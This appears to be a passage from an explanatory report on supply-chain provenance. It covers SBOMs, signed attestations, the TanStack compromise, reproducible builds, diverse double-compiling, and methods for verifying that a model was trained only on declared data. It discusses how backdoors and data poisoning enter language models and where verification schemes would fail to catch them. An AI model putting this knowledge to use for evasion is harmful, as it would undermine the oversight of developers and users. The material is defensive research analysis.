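A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a product's components, with their versions, suppliers and licences. When someone finds a payload in a library, a company with good SBOMs can search them for that library instead of examining every product. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for AI. An AI bill of materials can list a model's datasets, base model, settings and known limitations.

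Signing a bill of materials shows who made the claims in it, but an honest supplier can still leave out a component they don't know about. SolarWinds could have correctly listed every library in Orion without mentioning the SUNBURST backdoor.

### How many developers use these records?

Adoption is furthest along for ordinary software packages. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) dates attestations to 2023 on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and to 2024 on PyPI, its Python equivalent. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) compared five registries:

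| Registry | Share of sampled packages with this evidence on at least one release |
|---|---|
| npm | 43% with provenance |
| PyPI | 40% with an attestation |
| Maven Central (Java) | 99% with a PGP key, an older kind of signature |
| crates.io (Rust) | 13% with a record of the automated build, but no attestation |
| RubyGems | None in the records compared; a separate query found signatures for 5.9% of releases |

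The samples favour packages with frequent releases, so the shares across whole registries are probably lower. Maven Central's figure is so high because the registry requires signatures. An earlier comparison, *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024), found that a registry's policy had a large effect on how many maintainers signed, while news of major attacks had none.

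Figures for signed models are scarcer. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has used OMS to sign all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF reports that it has also integrated OMS into Kaggle, Google's hub. Neither source gives the share of users who check the signatures.

Developers on Hugging Face can sign commits, which are individual changes to a repository. This protects less than signing the finished package, because a repository can contain both signed and unsigned commits. Schorlemmer and colleagues found in 2024 that only 20.2% of signatures on Hugging Face were sound, compared with 100% on Docker Hub, which provided dedicated signing tools.

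### How complete and accurate is declared lineage?

Hugging Face has an optional field in which developers can name a model's parent. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, cite a measurement by Horwitz and others that more than 60% of the models on the site have no documented parent. Some of those are base models, which have no parent to declare. Training data is also poorly documented. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, traced 152,246 models, nearly all of which had at least one user like. They could link only 39,942 (26%) to a training dataset, even when they counted datasets named by a model's ancestors. Of the 12,514 different dataset names declared, they could match only 10,193 to a dataset on the site.

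Bills of materials for AI models have similar gaps. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an automatic tool to generate CycloneDX bills for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. Of these bills, 39.35% included dataset information. The average completeness score was 54.31 out of 100, and no model scored above 68.7. Almost every bill had a description, but only 0.22% of the descriptions went beyond placeholder text. Some fields, such as intended use, were empty in every bill, which may be a fault in the tool rather than in the models' documentation.

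When a model's metadata doesn't list its parent model, the description page sometimes names it. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested this on 2,055 cases in which researchers knew the parent and had removed the structured field that recorded it. A simple program that collected model names from the description page found the right parent in 54.3% of cases.

Much less research covers whether the declarations are true. Bin Adil and Aamir point out that Hugging Face doesn't verify the parent field, and they cite a dispute in which a model called Llama3-V turned out to be largely a copy of another project's model. Their tool checks descent from the weights. It takes the same sample of weights from two models, as lists a and b, and calculates

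cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖).

Fine-tuning moves the weights only slightly, so a parent and child score close to 1. Two unrelated lists of n random numbers typically score within about 1/√n of zero. The tool samples half a million weights from each type of matrix, which makes that margin roughly 0.001. A quantised copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

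The tool combines this score with three other measurements. In a test of 15 models against eight possible parents, it identified the right parent for all 13 models that had one and produced no false positives. The test was small, and other researchers have found ways to disguise a model's weights from such tools. The method also can't detect distillation, because a student model doesn't inherit its teacher's weights.

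### Valid signatures on malware

SolarWinds' infected updates and the tablet firmware containing Keenadu both had genuine signatures. In those cases the signature showed only who had released the file. An attack in May 2026 also produced malware with valid attestations.

The target was TanStack, a group of JavaScript packages. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) describes three steps:

1. The attacker proposed a change to the project from outside. A badly configured automatic check ran the attacker's code with the project's own permissions.
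2. That code planted files in a cache, a store of reusable files that the project's release build also used.
3. When the release build loaded the cache, the planted code took the build's login credential from memory and used it to sign and publish malicious packages.

The attacker published 84 malicious artefacts across 42 TanStack packages, and the malware spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository, build service and release process, so a user who checked all three would have found nothing wrong.

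Some reports described these as valid SLSA Level 3 (L3) attestations. The SLSA project disagrees, because npm's built-in provenance reaches only L2. At L3, one build can't plant files in another's cache or reach the platform's signing key, so a platform that met L3 would have blocked this attack route. The project is defending its own standard, but the planted cache files and the exposed credential do break its published rules. Even L3 wouldn't help if a malicious change passed review and entered the source code, because the platform would then be building what the project had approved.

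### What the records are still good for

After the TanStack attack, investigators knew which repository and release process had produced each bad package, so they could focus on that build instead of considering everyone who might have had an upload password. Two of the build runs had failed but still published packages, and SLSA suggests that an alert for this could have shortened the exposure by hours.

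A missing attestation can also suggest that a release is malicious. In March 2026 an attacker took over the npm account of the lead maintainer of axios, a widely used package, and published two malicious versions. Releases published from a hijacked account often lack the records that the project's usual build would produce. The installer pnpm can therefore be set to refuse any release with weaker evidence than an earlier one.

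When Santos-Grueiro tested this rule, it blocked the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages. A single legitimate security fix, which a maintainer had published by hand, caused 14 of those failures. Only 17.5% of compromised packages had earlier evidence for the rule to compare with. The rule flagged 17 malicious releases, but the attackers could have got 15 of them through by adding evidence. The much simpler rule of waiting a day before installing any new release would have kept out 36 of 41 malicious releases in the attacks he reconstructed, because the registries had removed them by then.

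Records are most useful after somebody has found a payload. If every developer recorded the hashes of their inputs, a publisher could search those records for the hash of an infected base model, then for the hashes of the models built from it, and so on until the search found nothing new. Binarly had no index of such hashes when it looked for descendants of the infected Debian images.

Missing records make a model's lineage harder to trace with each generation. If half of all derived models name their parent and the omissions are random, an investigator could trace a model back through three generations only one time in eight. In practice, the traceable models would tend to be those with careful developers, who may be the most likely to hear about the problem anyway.

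### Legal duties

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data (data poisoning) or on pretrained components (model poisoning). Annex IV requires the technical documentation to cover, where relevant, the provenance of the training data and how the provider used or modified other companies' pretrained systems. Such documentation is close to a lineage record, but the Act doesn't prescribe signatures or attestations.

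These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software sold in the EU. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must draw up an SBOM that lists at least a product's top-level dependencies, and must take care when they include other people's components. They don't have to publish the SBOM or list training data in it. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. The same deadline applies to severe security incidents, including those that could put malicious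 code into the product.

In 2022, the White House budget office required US federal agencies to obtain a signed statement of secure development practices from their software suppliers (memorandum M-22-18). In January 2026, it withdrew that general requirement and left each agency to decide what to ask for (memorandum M-26-05).

### Official advice

*AI Data Security* (2025), from the US National Security Agency and its partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends that organisations track where their data comes from, verify it with hashes and sign each revision. *A Shared Vision of Software Bill of Materials for Cybersecurity* (2025), from US agencies and a larger group of allies, encourages companies to produce and use SBOMs. Neither document is binding. SLSA, Sigstore and OMS are also voluntary, although a customer can require any of them in a contract.

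## How can an artefact be rebuilt so that an earlier payload cannot enter?

Provenance records can lead investigators to the last clean artefact in a lineage, but someone must still build a replacement without letting the payload back in. A *clean-room build* is a rebuild in an isolated environment that uses only verified inputs and no suspect artefacts. In copyright law, the term instead refers to a procedure in which one team describes what a program does and a second team, which has never seen its code, writes a new program from the description. That procedure keeps copied code out of the new program, but it doesn't prevent a payload in the second team's compiler from entering it.

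### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can produce bit-for-bit identical files. Many ordinary builds fail this test for harmless reasons. In *Reproducing Debian in the real world*, a talk about the Linux distribution Debian, Levsen (2026) attributes these failures mainly to dates and folder names that build tools write into their output.

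Once developers have removed these differences, comparing two builds reveals tampering with one of them. If a second builder had compiled Orion on a machine without SUNSPOT, the file would have had a different hash from the tampered one. The builder could have seen that something was wrong without knowing anything about the payload.

Debian runs a service that rebuilds the packages it distributes and compares the results. As of 9 May 2026, the service had reproduced 95.6% of packages for ordinary PC processors in trixie, the stable release, and 97.2% in forky, the release in preparation. Debian now normally keeps out of forky any new package that isn't reproducible and any updated package that has stopped being reproducible.

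These checks protect users only if their computers act on the results. Reproducible Builds (2026), the project behind much of this work, describes a demonstration in which a Debian system requires signed confirmation from two independent rebuilders before it installs a package. The package's dependencies must also pass. On the example computer in Levsen's talk, 60 of 2,268 packages were not reproducible. At that rate, 30 randomly chosen dependencies would all pass less than half the time.

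Independent builders can also produce identical copies of an infected file. The payload in XZ Utils was in the release archive, so an honest builder using that archive would have included it too. The builders' outputs would also match if they all used the same infected compiler. Reproducible Builds summarises a paper by Muto and Suzaki that makes this point and proposes recording which files a build actually reads.

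### Wheeler's diverse double-compiling

Thompson's infected compiler reinserts its payload even when it compiles clean source, so rebuilding it with itself does not reveal the infection. David A. Wheeler's test, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler. Schneier on Security's *Countering "Trusting Trust"* (2006) explains how it works.

As before, B(s) is the binary that compiler B produces from source s. Let A be the suspect compiler binary, s its published source and T an independent compiler. The tester then does the following:

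1. Compile the source with the independent compiler: Y = T(s).
2. Compile the same source again with the result: W = Y(s).
3. Compare W with A, bit by bit.

Y won't match A even if A is clean, because T generates different machine instructions. But Y is a working version of the compiler that s describes, so it should translate any program exactly as a clean A would. W is therefore the binary that a clean A would produce from its own source.

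The test compiles the compiler's source, s, with an independent compiler, T, to produce Y, then compiles s with Y to produce W. If the suspect compiler, A, is clean and compiled itself from s, W is identical to A. If A contains Thompson's payload, A still reproduces itself when it compiles s, but T doesn't insert the payload into Y, so W is the clean compiler and doesn't match A. With Cox's infected Unix compiler as the suspect, the test should produce a file of 10,724 bytes, compared with the suspect's 12,918, provided the tester could find an independent compiler for 1970s C.

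Schneier's version also compiles s twice starting from A and compares the two final results. This helps if the supplier originally built A with some other compiler.

The test depends on several assumptions:

- The suspect compiler is deterministic, meaning that it always produces the same output from the same input.
- The tester has the exact source, settings and libraries for A.
- T compiles s correctly. It can be very slow and produce slow code, since it only has to do this one job.
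- T doesn't contain a payload that reacts to s in the same way as A's. T could even be malicious in some other way. A compiler from another era or for another type of machine is less likely to share A's payload.
- The rest of the machine is honest. One of Schneier's readers pointed out that an infected operating system could alter a clean compiler in memory each time it ran.

Under these assumptions, a match proves that the binary corresponds to its source. Somebody still has to read the source, because it could contain a backdoor. A mismatch is weaker evidence, because an accidental compiler defect or a date in the file could also cause one.

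### Starting from 357 bytes

Wheeler's test needs an independent compiler, but that compiler could also carry a payload from whatever built it. Bootstrappable builds avoid this problem by starting from a program small enough for a person to check.

*The Full-Source Bootstrap* announced in 2023 that Guix, a system for building and installing software, could trace more than 22,000 packages back to a 357-byte program called hex0. Hex0 reads pairs of hexadecimal digits and writes the corresponding bytes. Its own source is a commented list of such pairs, so a reader can compare it with the binary digit by digit, which is why Guix's manual counts the binary itself as source.

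The builder uses hex0 to make a slightly more capable tool, uses that tool to make the next one, and after several steps has M2-Planet, a compiler for simple C. M2-Planet can compile GNU Mes, a program of about 5,000 lines that comes with a fuller C compiler. That compiler is used to build TinyCC, a small compiler, which can build old versions of GCC, the standard compiler on Linux. The old versions are then used to build newer ones.

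The chain still had gaps in 2023. To run the first builds, Guix used a ready-made binary of about 25 megabytes, more than 70,000 times the size of the seed. The full chain worked only on x86 processors, and Janneke listed the Linux kernel among the remaining problems. Newer software can also make bootstrapping harder. Since version 4.8, building GCC has required a C++ compiler, so Guix has to build older versions that need only C first.

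Neither a small seed nor an independent compiler protects against a malicious change in the source of one of the 22,000 packages.

### Why training runs differ

A developer can use all these methods on the software that trains a model. The training itself is harder to reproduce, because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, for example, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each sum rounds back down, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101.

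Training a model involves adding up very long lists of numbers. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, explain that graphics processors (GPUs) split this work among thousands of parallel threads, and that different GPU types split it differently, which can change the order of addition. Delays in reading memory can also change the order. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, add that two types of processor can draw different random numbers from the same seed, and that changing the number of machines can change the order of the training data. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a difference in the last digit of a sum can grow.

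Developers can force a fixed order of operations on a single type of machine. *DASH* (2026) describes this as increasingly standard in industry, where it helps engineers diagnose failed runs. But it reports that the fixed-order mode of FlashAttention-3, a routine used in training language models, can reduce throughput by up to 37.9%. Using the same seed is not enough, because *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that repeated post-training runs produced different bits even with the same base model, seed and division of work among GPUs.

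*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact reproducibility of large models a "tractable engineering problem". Most of its evidence comes from running finished models, where one team cut the slowdown from about 61.5% to 34.35%. Later training results partly support this view, but only for small models.

### An exact rerun repeats the poison

Even if a developer solves the rounding problem, an exact rerun on poisoned data produces the same backdoor, and people can't review the data as they would source code. Reading 11 trillion tokens would take about 275,000 years of full-time work, at 250 words a minute and about three words to every four tokens. A reader could also miss the payload, since the experiments with bird names and Hitler's biography used examples that looked harmless.

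Wheeler's test has no close equivalent for models. A second model with a different architecture has different weights, so the two can't be compared bit by bit, and if it trains on the same data it may learn the same trigger. Training the second model on separately collected data would be better, because poison in one dataset would then affect only one model. But two clean models also disagree on many questions, so a disagreement would be weak evidence of a payload.

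### Checking that a developer followed the declared recipe

Researchers have made more progress on a narrower question, whether a developer trained a model on the declared data and nothing else. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, ask the developer for a transcript containing the data, the code and the checkpoints saved along the way. They then use the fact that a model temporarily does better on text it has just seen. For a piece of text d and weights W, they calculate

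M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d.

M should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d. If it doesn't, the developer may have invented the checkpoint or skipped some data. The developer also has to derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset, which makes it hard to construct a false history that leads to the same model.

These tests would increase training computation by about 1.3%, and the team tried them on models of up to a billion parameters. However, an auditor can't measure M for text the developer has hidden. Retraining parts of the run can reveal larger additions, but Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect the small additions that insert a backdoor.

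Srivastava and colleagues made it possible for an auditor to repeat a training run exactly on a different GPU. The trainer computes at higher precision than the model needs and rounds the results, which removes most of the differences between GPUs. Occasionally two GPUs produce values on either side of a rounding boundary, so the trainer records which way it rounded wherever this might happen, and the auditor rounds the same way. Both hash their checkpoints. If the hashes differ, they use binary search to find the first checkpoint that differs, which takes about 20 comparisons for a million checkpoints.

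Srivastava and colleagues' method gave identical weights on three types of GPU, but the auditor has to repeat the whole training run. Cryptographic proofs would avoid this but are far slower. One published proof system took 22 minutes for a single training step of an image model, compared with 6 seconds for Srivastava and colleagues' method. In *Verde* (2025), several trainers do the same job and a referee recalculates only the disputed part, so the total computation is at least double that of a single run.

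### Newer methods at one to two billion parameters

Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, trained Open-1B, a model of 1.61 billion parameters, using a method that fixes the order of every calculation across different types of hardware. They published the data, the code and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a single training step on an ordinary computer and compare the result with the published record.

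No single auditor could afford to replay the whole run, so the team wants many people to check a few steps each. At the main batch size, training on 400 billion tokens takes about 85,000 steps, and somebody could have added undeclared data in any of them. If 85,000 people each picked one step at random, about 37% of the steps would go unchecked, so somebody would have to assign steps to people. Gensyn describes its library of reproducible operations as proprietary, which could leave auditors relying on one company's tools.

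Training took 29.5 days on 48 GPUs. The paper estimates that reproducible training takes about five times as long as ordinary optimised training, but this excludes the time spent calculating a hash after every step. With hashing included, the paper's speed measurements imply that it takes about 6.7 times as long. The slowdown also limited the amount of training data, and Donaghy and colleagues say the model does worse on standard tests as a result.

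In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) propose a check that requires much less computation. At every update, a program on the trainer's machine signs a record of the data and a compact summary of the weights. The program also replays a random 1% of the updates to check whether they followed the declared method. On a model with 2 billion parameters, the check increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

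Suppose each replay catches any undeclared data in its update. An attacker who spreads 250 poisoned documents over 250 updates would then escape with a probability of

0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 8%.

An attacker who put all 250 in a single update would escape detection 99% of the time, though Souly and colleagues' results suggest a model learns a backdoor less well that way. The practical version of the method also assumes the trainer can't tamper with the signing program, which runs on the trainer's own machine and is protected mainly by disguising its code.

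| Method | Largest model tested (parameters) | Cost | Could it catch a few undeclared poisoned documents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 1 billion | 1.3% of training computation, plus any retraining | Not reliably |
| Srivastava and colleagues | 117 million (fine-tuning) | 1.2 to 1.4 times normal training time for the trainer, 1.3 to 1.7 times for the auditor | Yes, if the auditor repeats the whole run |
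| Open-1B | 1.61 billion | About 5 times normal training, or 6.7 with hashing | Yes, if auditors cover every step |
| Training Witnesses | 2 billion | Up to 1.19 times normal training time | Probably, if they are spread over many updates |

All four methods would approve a model whose declared data contained the poison.

### A clean-room procedure for a model

A company that found a payload in one of its models could combine these methods with ordinary security measures:

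1. Choose starting weights that the payload can't have reached, either a base model checked against a trusted record or random numbers generated from a recorded seed.
2. Freeze the data by storing a copy and recording its hash, because a dataset made of web addresses can change between runs. Remove everything written by the suspect model or its descendants, since students can learn payloads from such text. Then screen the rest with tools that don't descend from the suspect model.
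3. Train on isolated machines, with software from reproducible builds where possible. The suspect model must not write code, filter data or grade answers for the new one.
4. Require a second person to approve every change to the data, code or settings.
5. Sign the hash of each checkpoint, store it in a log that nobody can alter, and replay randomly chosen steps on separate machines.
6. Have a separate team test the finished model for the known payload and look for others. The team should repeat the tests after typical fine-tuning, in case a backdoor is dormant.

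Screening the data is the weakest step. Investigators who don't know which documents carried the payload have to rely on filters that may miss some, and the other five steps don't make up for that.

### Which steps are already in use?

Parts of this procedure are established practice. Developers routinely save checkpoints during large training runs, and the official advice and SLSA levels described earlier cover signed datasets and isolated builds. The highest level of SLSA's Source Track also requires review by two people. However, SLSA's rules are for software, and a platform can meet them without checking a model's training data.

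Some AI companies have adopted similar controls for a different purpose. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) includes two-person approval for access to model weights, and RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) sets out five levels of protection. Both documents are mainly about preventing theft, but an insider can poison a dataset without stealing the weights.

Replaying training steps, excluding a suspect model's outputs and testing for dormant backdoors are still mostly research proposals. Gensyn built Open-1B, a working example of replay, to demonstrate transparency rather than to recover from an attack. No company appears to have published an account of a complete clean-room retraining of a large model.

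### The price of starting again

Open-1B used about 34,000 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $68,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. Large models cost much more. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2024* estimated computation costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Gemini Ultra, both from 2023.

The earlier estimate for training a model with 520 billion parameters was about $48 million. If the overheads stayed the same at that size, which nobody has tested, Training Witnesses would raise the cost to about $57 million. Open-1B's method would raise it to about $320 million and lengthen the run from 99 days to nearly two years.

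Fine-tuning costs so much less than pretraining that even a sevenfold increase would be affordable. A company with a trustworthy base model could therefore adopt exact replay for fine-tuning long before it could for pretraining.
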